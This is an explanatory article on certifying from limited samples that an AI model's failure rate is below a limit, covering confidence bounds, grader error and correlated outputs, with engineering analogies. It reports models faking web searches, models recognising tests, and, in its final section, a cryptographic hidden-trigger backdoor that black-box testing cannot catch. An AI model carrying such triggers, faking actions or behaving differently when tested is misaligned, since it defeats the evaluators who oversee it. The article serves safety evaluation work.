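# Certifying that an AI model rarely fails from a small evaluation sample, and what automated graders and synthetic data can save

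## What a safety certificate from a sample claims

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, generate their replies partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer one time and a dangerous one the next. Before releasing a model, developers run it on test inputs and look for failures in the outputs, such as a recipe for a poison or a lie to the user about what the model has just done. Nobody can check every output a model will ever produce, so statistical certification uses the checked outputs to infer an upper limit on how often the model fails in general.

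A certificate, in this technical sense, is a statement that a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, made by a procedure that wrongly certifies at most a fixed share of the time, such as 5%.

### Failure rate, limit and confidence

A model's failure rate is the probability that its output counts as a failure when the input comes from a stated distribution and the model samples its reply as usual. The distribution specifies which inputs occur and how often. A failure rate has no meaning without one, because the same model might fail on one in a million homework questions and one in fifty questions written to make it fail.

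The rule has to be specific. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave with real users. They took conversations that people had held with an earlier model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The team left out enterprise accounts, temporary chats, traffic from outside software and anything with a file attached. A rate measured this way describes the kind of traffic sampled. It may also be a fair guide to other traffic, but showing that would take separate evidence.

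The target limit, written ε, is the failure rate that the certificate rules out. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, set certification up as a hypothesis test. If r is the true failure rate, the two hypotheses are

H₀: r ≥ ε (the model is unsafe)  
H₁: r < ε (the model is safe enough).

H₀ is the null hypothesis, which the tester assumes is true until the data make it hard to believe. The developer earns a certificate by rejecting H₀. The developer must therefore show that the model is safe, and the model stays uncertified if there is too little data to reject H₀.

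A tester can mistakenly certify a model whose true failure rate is at or above the limit (a type I error) or refuse one whose true rate is below it (a type II error). No test on a limited sample can eliminate both risks. In their experiments, Feng and colleagues hold the risk of wrongful certification at 5% and compare procedures by how rarely they lead to a wrongful refusal. They treat the two errors differently because a wrongful certificate can expose the public to an unsafe model, while a wrongful refusal holds back a useful one and can often be corrected by more testing.

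One of Feng and colleagues' simulations uses a very lax failure limit of 25% and 100 independent outputs labelled by people. To keep the chance of a wrongful certificate under 5%, the tester may certify a model only when 17 or fewer outputs are failures, because a model that fails exactly 25% of the time will do that well by luck in about 4% of tests. A model that fails 10% of the time passes in about 99% of tests. A model that fails 20% of the time is also under the limit, but the tester will refuse to certify it nearly three times out of four, so a refusal is poor evidence that a model is unsafe.

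The confidence level is one minus the permitted share of wrongful certificates, so 95% in this example. It is a property of the procedure. A tester who applied the procedure to many models, all of them over the limit, would certify at most about one in twenty. A certificate at 95% confidence does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how common safe models are among those that come in for testing.

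The tester usually computes an upper confidence bound, a number that lies above the true failure rate with the stated confidence, and certifies the model if that bound is below ε. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article on testing machines such as drones and autonomous ships, contrasts this kind of bound with the weaker report "we found no failures in this sample". DNV stresses that the bound holds only if the test conditions resemble the real system closely enough and the assumed distribution of operating conditions is correct.

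### Why one failure in 100,000 can be too many

How low to set ε depends on how heavily people will use the model. The expected number of failures is the number of outputs multiplied by the failure rate, so a model that fails once in 100,000 outputs will produce, over a billion outputs,

1,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10,000 failures on average.

A widely used AI product can reach a billion outputs quickly. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that users sent 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, or a billion about every nine hours. By September 2026, OpenAI's products had more than a billion weekly users, according to *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold only hundreds to thousands of queries. The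 model in this example would produce no failures on a test of 1,000 outputs 99 times out of 100.

At this scale, a small error in a predicted percentage can mean a large error in the number of cases. Williams and colleagues predicted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would show what they call calculator hacking (using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search) in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies. After release, the measured rate was 35.2 per 100,000. Over a billion replies of the same kind, that would be 352,000 cases instead of the predicted 17,000.

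The multiplication holds even when failures come in clumps, so the expected number is still 10,000. But clumping widens the spread around that number and reduces what a tester can learn from a given number of outputs. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) treats every output as an independent trial, an idea from reliability engineering, and warns that this is only an approximation, since conditions on a shared server can affect many outputs together.

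The expected number of failures also doesn't measure how harmful each one is. Ten thousand faked web searches may be tolerable across a billion replies. But if a single failure would be a catastrophe, even one expected failure is too many, so the limit on the failure rate has to be well below one in a billion.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

Writers on AI safety often object that averages are irrelevant. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety work must bound worst-case outcomes, because good average performance can conceal rare but severe failures. The objection is fair up to a point, but people use "worst case" for at least three different things, and a random sample gives much more evidence about some of them than others.

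A random sample can directly address rare, severe failures when the input distribution stays fixed, but the number of tests required is an obstacle. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) notes that a tester needs at least 1/ε trials to be confident that the failure rate is below ε. Importance sampling can reduce the number of tests. The tester draws from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each draw to recover the original failure rate. In DNV's driving example, the tester runs many more tests in which a car follows another too closely, and gives each of them less weight.

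**The worst subgroup, or a shifted distribution.** Suppose the overall failure rate is one in 100,000, but every failure falls within 1% of the traffic, such as conversations in one language. Speakers of that language face a failure rate of one in 1,000, and if their share of the traffic grows to 10%, the overall rate rises tenfold even though the model hasn't changed. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) formally defines this sense of worst case. The tester chooses which features may shift, which must stay fixed, and how large the subgroup should be. The method then searches the existing data for the subgroup of that size with the highest average loss.

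A certificate that the overall failure rate is below ε also bounds the failure rate in each subgroup, but more loosely. If a subgroup makes up a share s of the traffic, its failure rate is below ε/s. This bound is weak for small subgroups, and the certificate gives no bound for situations missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of emergency department records, which cannot show how a model will perform in intensive care, because some events in intensive care never happen in an emergency department.

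**The single worst input that an adversary could find.** How often an input occurs doesn't matter here. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes the expected risk, an average over the distribution that samples can estimate, from the worst-case risk, the largest loss on any possible input. Finding that maximum by brute force would mean searching the whole space of inputs. A string of odd characters may be too improbable ever to appear in a random sample, but an attacker can type it in.

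The natural remedy is to attack the model on purpose, but this can only prove that a bad input exists. If an attack fails, it may just have been too weak. Uesato and colleagues examined defences meant to stop tiny changes to a picture from fooling image classifiers. One of them, PixelDefend, had 75% accuracy under the original attacks but less than 10% under stronger ones.

Jones and colleagues treat each query as having its own probability of eliciting the bad behaviour, and forecast the highest such probability among, for example, 90,000 random queries. This worst case covers only queries that will plausibly arrive, a much narrower set than everything an adversary could type. Sampling can also miss hidden triggers, which are conditions that are rare in testing but common in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives formal limits for this problem.

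### Human labels, graders and synthetic data

We have assumed so far that the tester can tell a failure from an acceptable output. Human labels are the trusted but expensive way to make that judgment, and by convention analysts usually treat them as correct. Feng and colleagues warn that any bias in the human labels carries over directly into the certificate.

Human review is slow and expensive, so developers rely on automated judges called graders, usually language models or classifiers. Their verdicts are cheap but may be wrong. Suppose a model produces 100,000 outputs, including 100 failures, and a grader checks every output.

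| | Human label: failure | Human label: acceptable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader flags the output | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Grader passes the output | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The grader's sensitivity, the share of true failures that it flags, is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable outputs that it flags, is 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. But its precision, the share of flagged outputs that are true failures, is only 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%. When failures are rare, even a small false-positive rate applies to so many acceptable outputs that false alarms far outnumber the true failures flagged.

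Anyone who took the flags at face value would report a failure rate of 1.09%, nearly eleven times the true 0.1%. Feng and colleagues use the general relation:

share flagged = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × failure rate.

A grader can also make the failure rate look too low, which is the error that leads to wrongful certificates. If it raises no false alarms but misses half the failures, the apparent rate will be half the true one. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their published rates are the rates at which fixed graders flagged outputs, and they describe those graders as validated but possibly imperfect. One way to correct such estimates is prediction-powered inference (PPI). It takes an estimate from many grader labels and subtracts the grader's average error, which the tester measures on a small human-labelled set.

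"Synthetic data" can mean real outputs with machine-made labels, such as those from a grader. It can also mean test cases written by a machine, as when Jones and colleagues had a version of Anthropic's Claude write 100,000 queries asking for dangerous instructions. With machine-made labels, the tester still has a sample from the right distribution, though the labels can be wrong. Machine-written test cases replace that distribution, so even a perfectly measured failure rate may be the rate for inputs that no user would send.

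A planted failure is an output known to be a failure, which the tester makes or chooses to see whether the grader catches it. Planted failures can help measure the grader's sensitivity, but they give no information about how often the model fails on its own.

### What to write down before testing

The tester should fix the distribution, the definition of a failure, the limit, the confidence level and the unit of sampling before seeing any results. A tester who chooses them afterwards can nearly always find a combination that the model passes, so the promised 5% no longer holds. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and froze their predictions before looking at the held-out measurements from real use. However, they had changed their pipeline after the model's release, and the predictions incorporated that change.

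The most important details to record about the distribution are where the inputs come from and what the tester left out. Realism also matters because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

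The measured failure rate can depend as much on the definition of a failure as on the model. Broadwater counts any output that the grader does not label safe and coherent as a failure, so gibberish counts as well as dangerous advice. A tester who counted only dangerous advice could report a lower rate from the same outputs.

The limit is easier to judge when the percentage is converted into a number of events. Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at or above roughly 0.003% of traffic, the lowest incidence they expected to be able to detect. A behaviour at that threshold would occur about 30,000 times in a billion replies. The confidence level should reflect the consequences of a wrongful certificate, and DNV's illustration uses 99.9%.

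The unit of sampling is the easiest of the five to overlook. A failure rate can be per reply, per conversation or per user, and the choice changes the number. If one reply in 100,000 fails, as many as one in 5,000 conversations of twenty replies may contain a failure. A rate can also apply to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that rewording a harmful query without changing its meaning can change the probability of a harmful answer, so the rate for one query is a poor guide to the model's general behaviour.

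The unit also determines how much evidence the tester has. Suppose the tester collects 100 replies to each of 100 prompts, and the model either always fails on a given prompt or never does. The tester has 10,000 outputs, but the replies after the first to each prompt add no information. The effective sample size is the number of independent, directly labelled outputs that would give as much information as the data in hand. In this extreme case it is 100.

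## How many labelled outputs a bound needs

Suppose a tester draws n outputs independently from the stated distribution, people label all of them, and none is a failure. The true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. Each output is acceptable with probability 1 − p, so the probability of a clean record (no failures) is (1 − p)ⁿ. With n = 100, a model that fails 1% of the time has a clean record in 37% of tests, so a clean record is weak evidence against a 1% failure rate. A model that fails 5% of the time has a clean record in only 0.6% of tests.

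The upper confidence bound marks the point where a clean record becomes too unlikely. At 95% confidence, the tester finds it by solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 100 labelled outputs contain no failures, the upper bound on the model's failure rate is 2.95%. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of producing 100 outputs without a failure.

### The rule of three

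A simpler formula is accurate enough for most purposes. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters*, takes the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.9957, rounds it to −3 and arrives at

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, and it works well once n is at least 100. To certify that a failure rate is below ε, the tester therefore needs about 3/ε outputs without a single failure. The exact numbers are:

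| Target limit ε | Clean outputs needed at 95% confidence | Clean outputs needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires about 50% more labels, while lowering the limit tenfold requires ten times as many. Ruling out a behaviour at 0.003% of traffic, the threshold in Williams and colleagues' registered hypothesis, would take about 100,000 clean outputs. If a person needs a minute to label each output, establishing a limit of one in a million would take about 50,000 hours, or 25 people working full time for a year.

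When none of n outputs fails, some analysts assume that the next one would have failed, which gives an estimated failure rate of 1/(n + 1). Scholz calculates that this estimate, used as an upper bound, has only about 63% confidence.

Many researchers skip such calculations. Only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics, according to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026). But the bound is easy to work out from a published count. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reports that the model refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one test. With zero failures in 150 requests, the failure rate is below 2.0% at 95% confidence. That still allows nearly 20,000 harmful answers per million requests of the same kind. This bound also assumes that the 150 requests are independent random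 draws from the requests that matter, not ones that the testers wrote or picked.

### Why fewer labels cannot be enough

A cleverer statistical rule cannot certify a model with fewer labels if independent pass/fail labels are all it uses. To see why, take a model whose failure rate is exactly ε. This model counts as unsafe, so the rule may certify it in at most 5% of tests. But the model produces a clean record with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and a rule that certifies every clean record will wrongly certify it at least that often. The rule therefore needs

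(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which is the condition behind the table above.

A rule that never certified a clean record would be useless, because a perfect model always produces one. The only alternative to always certifying a clean record is to certify it some of the time, for instance by tossing a weighted coin. If the rule certifies a clean record with probability q, it wrongly certifies the borderline model with probability at least q(1 − ε)ⁿ, so q can be at most 0.05/(1 − ε)ⁿ. With 1,000 outputs and a limit of 0.1%, q can be at most 13.6%, so even a perfect model would go uncertified more than six times out of seven.

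Using fewer human labels therefore requires other information, such as a grader's verdicts on many more outputs, a sample from a distribution in which failures are common, or evidence from before the test.

### When some outputs are failures

If x of the n outputs are failures, the tester looks for the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would occur in just 5% of tests:

Σᵢ₌₀ˣ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

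where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n outputs fail. The solution is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which dates from 1934. Spreadsheets and statistical packages can compute it directly, because it equals the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. For 100 outputs it is 3.0% with no failures, 4.7% with one and 6.2% with two. In an example from Scholz, 12 failures in 1,600 trials is an observed rate of 0.75%, and the upper bound is 1.21%.

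Scholz proves that this bound lies above the true failure rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, and exactly 95% of the time for certain rates.

Testers should check whether their software gives a one-sided bound or a two-sided interval, because a certificate needs only the upper limit. A 95% two-sided interval splits the permitted 5% chance of error between its two ends, so for 100 outputs with no failures its upper limit is 3.6%, compared with 3.0% for a one-sided bound. A tester who uses the two-sided limit is working at 97.5% confidence and needs 23% more labels to certify the same failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided form to bound the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to one fixed prompt.

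Nazeri and colleagues also show how the bounds change as a sample grows. At a lower setting of the model's randomness, they saw no harmful replies, and the lower bound stayed at zero. At a higher setting, they saw four, and the bounds jumped. An upper bound falls slowly as acceptable outputs accumulate and jumps with each failure. A single failure also shows that the rate isn't zero. *First time seeing a rare event*, a blog post, gives the example of a person who finds one two-tailed dog after looking at 100,000 dogs. It gives a 95% interval of about 1 to 47 in a million for the share of dogs with two tails.

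The interval in most introductory textbooks fails badly here. It uses the normal approximation,

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

where p̂ is the observed failure rate. With no failures, p̂ is zero, the square root is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, as if the tester had proved the model perfect. Resampling the data with replacement, a popular alternative called the bootstrap, has the same flaw, because every resample of a clean record is also clean.

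Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small test sets, with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and counted how often such intervals contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The error is much larger when failures are rare. If a model fails 1% of the time, 37% of tests with 100 outputs will show no failures, and the normal interval excludes the true rate in all of those, so it can contain the true rate at most 63% of the time.

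Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation from 1927, and consider Clopper–Pearson too wide. Their advice is good for reporting a model's accuracy, but the Wilson bound is slightly too low for a certificate. After 100 outputs with no failures, its one-sided 95% bound is about 2.6%. A model with that failure rate would pass 100 outputs without a failure in about 6.9% of tests, more than the 5% that a 95% bound permits. Scholz prefers Clopper–Pearson for accidents and other rare events, and considers any extra caution an advantage.

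### How often a safe model passes

A test that allows no failures often rejects models that meet the limit. With n = 3/ε, a model whose failure rate is half the limit will have 1.5 failures on average, and its chance of passing is e^(−1.5), or about 22%. A model at a tenth of the limit passes about 74% of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a model needs a failure rate of about 1/28 of the limit.

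The tester can be more forgiving by allowing one or two failures, but must then collect more labels to keep the risk of wrongful certification at 5%. For a limit of 0.1%:

| Failures allowed | Labelled outputs needed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |

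Allowing one failure requires 58% more labels, and allowing two requires 110% more. The extra labels are worthwhile if the developer believes the model's failure rate is far below the limit, because the chance of an undeserved refusal drops from 26% to 8% with one allowed failure, or 3% with two. Allowing one or two failures helps much less if the failure rate is only slightly below the limit. To give a model with half the limit's failure rate an 80% chance of passing, the tester would have to allow 12 failures in about 19,400 outputs, more than six times the minimum sample.

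### Stopping when the result looks good

The tester has to choose the sample size and the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose the plan allows no failures in 2,995 outputs, but one output fails. The tester extends the sample to 4,742 outputs, where one failure is allowed, and if a second output fails, extends it again to 6,294, where two are allowed. Each test on its own would pass a model exactly at the limit 5% of the time. Used in sequence, the tests give that model three chances to pass, and it passes 9.4% of the time (5.0% at the first stage, 2.6% at the second and 1.8% at the third).

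The risk keeps growing as the tester checks the results more often. A tester who computed an ordinary 95% bound after every output, and could keep testing indefinitely, would eventually certify any model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit. Discarding a failed test and starting again also raises the risk, because five separate attempts, each with a 5% chance of passing, give such a model a 23% chance of passing at least once. But a tester who allows no failures can safely stop at the first failure, because the model can no longer pass.

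Anytime-valid bounds hold no matter when the tester stops. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, use them to certify ordinary software, and note that standard bounds such as Wilson's are valid only at a fixed sample size. A simple version for pass/fail labels keeps a running score that starts at 1. The tester picks a rate a below the limit, multiplies the score by (1 − a)/(1 − ε) after each acceptable output, and multiplies it by a/ε after each failure. If the true failure rate is exactly ε, the average multiplier is

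(1 − ε) × (1 − a)/(1 − ε) + ε × a/ε = (1 − a) + a = 1,

so the score has no tendency to grow. If the true rate is higher, the average multiplier is below 1. A result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that an unsafe model's score has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can look after every output and certify the model as soon as the score gets there.

With a limit of 0.1% and a set to a tenth of that, the score reaches 20 after 3,327 outputs if none fail, about 11% more than the fixed test needs. A failure cuts the score to a tenth, and recovering takes about 2,560 acceptable outputs. Setting a to zero gives the fixed test, which certifies after 2,995 outputs without a failure, but a single failure then reduces the score to zero permanently.

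### Outputs that fail together

All of these numbers assume that the outputs are independent, which several replies to the same prompt usually aren't. Let m be the number of replies per prompt, and ρ the correlation between the labels of two replies to the same prompt, which is 0 if the replies fail independently and 1 if they always get the same label. The effective sample size is

n_eff = (number of outputs) / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

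For 100 prompts with 10 replies each and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000/5.5, or about 182. If all 1,000 outputs are acceptable, the upper bound is 1.6%, not the 0.3% that 1,000 independent outputs would give. Collecting more replies to the same prompts hardly helps, because the effective sample size would never exceed 200.

This formula comes from the variance of the measured failure rate, but the chance of seeing no failures also depends on how failures are spread over the prompts. When failures are rare and the correlation is 0.5, finding none in these 1,000 outputs is as strong evidence as finding none in 200 to 550 independent outputs, so a tester who uses 182 is being conservative.

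A clean record, in which every label is "acceptable", looks the same whether the replies fail independently or all together, so it can't be used to estimate the correlation. Bowyer and colleagues describe a common correction, clustered standard errors, which adds a term to the variance for each pair of outputs in the same group. Each term is the product of the two outputs' differences from the average. In a clean record these differences are all zero, so the correction is zero whatever the true correlation. Bowyer and colleagues also found that, even when there are failures, intervals with this correction missed the true rate too often in small samples.

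It is safer not to rely on an estimate of the correlation, because one taken from an earlier model that failed more often may not hold for the new model. If prompts are plentiful, the tester can sample one reply to each. Otherwise, the tester can count a prompt as failed if any of its 10 replies fails, and treat the 100 prompts as the sample. If no prompt fails, the tester can certify that fewer than 3.0% of prompts produce a failure in ten tries. The failure rate per reply can't be higher than that share, so the bound holds for any correlation between replies.

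Prompts can also be related to each other. If the 150 coding requests in Anthropic's test were variations on 30 themes, and the model treated all requests on a theme alike, the effective sample size would be 30 and the bound would rise from 2.0% to 9.5%.

### The same problem in aircraft and cars

Engineers faced these numbers long before language models existed. The most frequently quoted requirement for civil aircraft computers was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testing one copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

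Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a long run without failures says about the future. They imagined an observer who starts out knowing almost nothing about the failure rate and then sees a program run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that the program will last another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

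So after 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of a failure within the next 1,000. By the same reasoning, after a model produces 3,000 clean outputs, the chance that the next 3,000 will all be clean is 50%, and the chance that the next billion will be is about three in a million.

Repairing each failure doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini looked at test data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the failure-free hours before it may not count for the repaired program. A developer who retrains a language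 model after a failed test has the same difficulty, because the earlier outputs came from a different model.

Another idea was to combine several only moderately reliable programs. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written versions of a program that vote on every answer, each wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent and the programs run once a second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If the errors are not independent, the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. To show that the errors are independent enough, engineers would have to measure how often two versions fail together, and that rate is as small as the one they wanted to certify. A developer who multiplies a model's failure rate by the miss rate of a safety filter makes the same untested assumption of independence.

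*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) does the calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. To show at 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years at 25 miles an hour, day and night. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test of 5 billion miles would have a 50% chance of showing that they are safer. An 80% chance would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish that the cars are safe.

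*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends probabilistic testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Language models are easier to test than cars in one respect, because a developer can run many copies at once and collect a million outputs far faster than a fleet can drive a million miles. But someone still has to decide which outputs are failures, so the limit is how many outputs can be labelled.

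### Evidence from before the test

Testers usually have some evidence about a system's safety before they test it. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, objects to Kalra and Paddock's approach because nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions, which justify some confidence in it before it is driven on the road. Bayesian statistics can take such evidence into account. The tester expresses the evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. This gives a probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the limit, which a confidence level doesn't provide.

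When the data contain few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior. For a limit of 0.1% and a required probability of 95%, a uniform prior, under which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, requires 2,994 clean outputs, one fewer than the ordinary test. The Jeffreys prior, another conventional choice, has more of its weight near 0 and 1 and requires only about 1,900. A tester could therefore reduce the number of labels needed by more than a thousand by switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior, without learning anything about the model.

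*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) proposes a more careful method, conservative Bayesian inference. The tester states only a partial prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at or below the engineering goal. Many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest probability, after testing, that the system is safe enough.

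Write g for the engineering goal, which is stricter than the limit ε, and θ for the prior confidence that the model meets it. After a clean record, the least favourable prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly g and the remaining 1 − θ on a rate just above ε. The good model is then as bad as the belief allows, and the bad model is as hard as possible to tell from a safe one. The probability that the model is below the limit is

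θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues apply this to Kalra and Paddock's example, supposing that the developer's goal is to make cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. If the developer was 90% confident before road testing that the cars met this goal, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough to show with 95% probability that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If the developer was only 10% confident, it takes 476 million miles, far more than Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

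For a language model with a limit of 0.1% and a goal of 0.001%, the same formula requires about 755 clean outputs with a prior confidence of 90%, about 2,970 with 50% and about 5,190 with 10%. In this example, prior evidence saves labels only if it makes the developer more than about 50% confident that the model meets the goal, which is a hundred times stricter than the limit. The method never supports a limit below the goal g, however many clean outputs the tester collects, because the prior belief gives no reason to think that the model is better than its goal.

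The prior confidence needs its own evidence, which might be a developer's good track record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that someone who starts with no opinion about a development method, and then sees it succeed n times out of n, should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five earlier models that all met the goal would justify a prior confidence of 6/7, or 86%, and cut the requirement to about 1,160 clean outputs. But this assumes that the new model resembles the old ones in every way that matters, and that someone has verified that all five met the goal. Littlewood and Strigini think such assumptions are probably optimistic for software.

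A small test also cannot make up for a weak prior when the target is very demanding. In another of their examples, an observer wants to conclude that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand. Even if the program never fails during the test, the observer can reach that conclusion only by having essentially believed it beforehand.

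## What a sampled bound leaves open about the worst case

A bound from a random sample limits the average failure rate over the test distribution, and each input affects that average only in proportion to how often it occurs. If a model always fails on one prompt that makes up a share q of the test distribution, that prompt adds q to the failure rate. A certificate that the failure rate is below 0.1% therefore rules out such a prompt only if q is at least 0.1%.

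Most possible prompts are far rarer than that. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ twenty-word strings, nearly all of which have a negligible chance of appearing in a test. If q is 10⁻³⁰, a billion test outputs have a one in 10²¹ chance of including the prompt. The certificate can be correct, however large the sample, even if the model fails every time someone types such a prompt.

A tester can measure the failure rate on one prompt by sampling many replies to it, and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a way to do this with fewer samples. But to find the highest failure rate across all possible prompts, the tester would have to repeat the measurement for each one or assume that similar prompts fail at similar rates.

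### Hidden triggers

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* analyses models that behave safely except on inputs containing a hidden trigger. The tester sees only inputs and outputs. The paper uses these symbols:

- m is the number of queries that the tester makes.
- ε is the probability that a test input contains the trigger. (Only in this subsection does ε have this meaning, instead of the target limit.)
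- δ is the probability that an input in real use contains the trigger.
- L is the difference between the model's average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it. Losses run from 0 to 1, so with pass/fail labels L is a difference in failure rates.

The first theorem concerns a passive tester, who draws inputs at random from the test distribution. Compare a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same outputs whenever the trigger is absent. With probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, none of the m inputs contains the trigger, and the results look the same for both models. The tester must then give both the same estimate, although their true losses in use differ by at least δL. For one of the two models, the expected error is at least

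(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Suppose the trigger occurs in one in 100,000 test inputs but 10% of inputs in real use, and the model fails exactly when the trigger is present. With 10,000 test outputs, the expected error is at least 2.3 percentage points. About nine times out of ten, all 10,000 outputs will be clean, and the tester will correctly certify that the failure rate on the test distribution is below 0.03%, even though the model will fail 10% of the time in real use.

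An adaptive tester can choose each query in the light of earlier answers and doesn't have to stick to the test distribution. For this case, the paper assigns every possible input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and the input is a trigger if its number is below ε. These triggers have no pattern to learn. Whichever input the tester tries next has a probability ε of being a trigger, so the chance of finding one in m queries is at most mε. For the worst model, the expected error is at least

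(εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same ε, L and m as before, this bound is about two in a million, roughly 10,000 times smaller than the passive bound. It is so small because triggers without a pattern are, on average, as rare in real use as in testing, so this construction cannot make δ much larger than ε. The bound also falls to zero once m reaches 1/ε. The theorem therefore shows only that, if triggers have no pattern, choosing queries cleverly does not remove the need for the roughly 1/ε tests that random sampling requires.

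A third theorem uses cryptography to make a trigger that is almost never present in testing but always present in use. The trigger relies on a trapdoor one-way function f, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves only if f(π) = x. If each part is 128 bits long, a random test input meets this condition with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. Someone with the key can find a matching π for any x, so δ can be 1. A tester with realistic computing power but no key can hardly do better than guess whether the model is safe.

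This result fails if the tester can compute f, because the tester could then pick any π, calculate f(π) and have a working trigger. The theorem therefore applies much better to an outside evaluator who can only send prompts than to a developer who can inspect the model's code and weights.

### Do trained models have such triggers?

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* acknowledges that its models are worst-case constructions and that its bounds do not imply typical trained models behave this way. The proofs assume that the trigger completely changes the model's outputs on inputs that contain it and has no effect on any other output. The cryptographic theorem also assumes deliberate sabotage by someone who holds a secret key.

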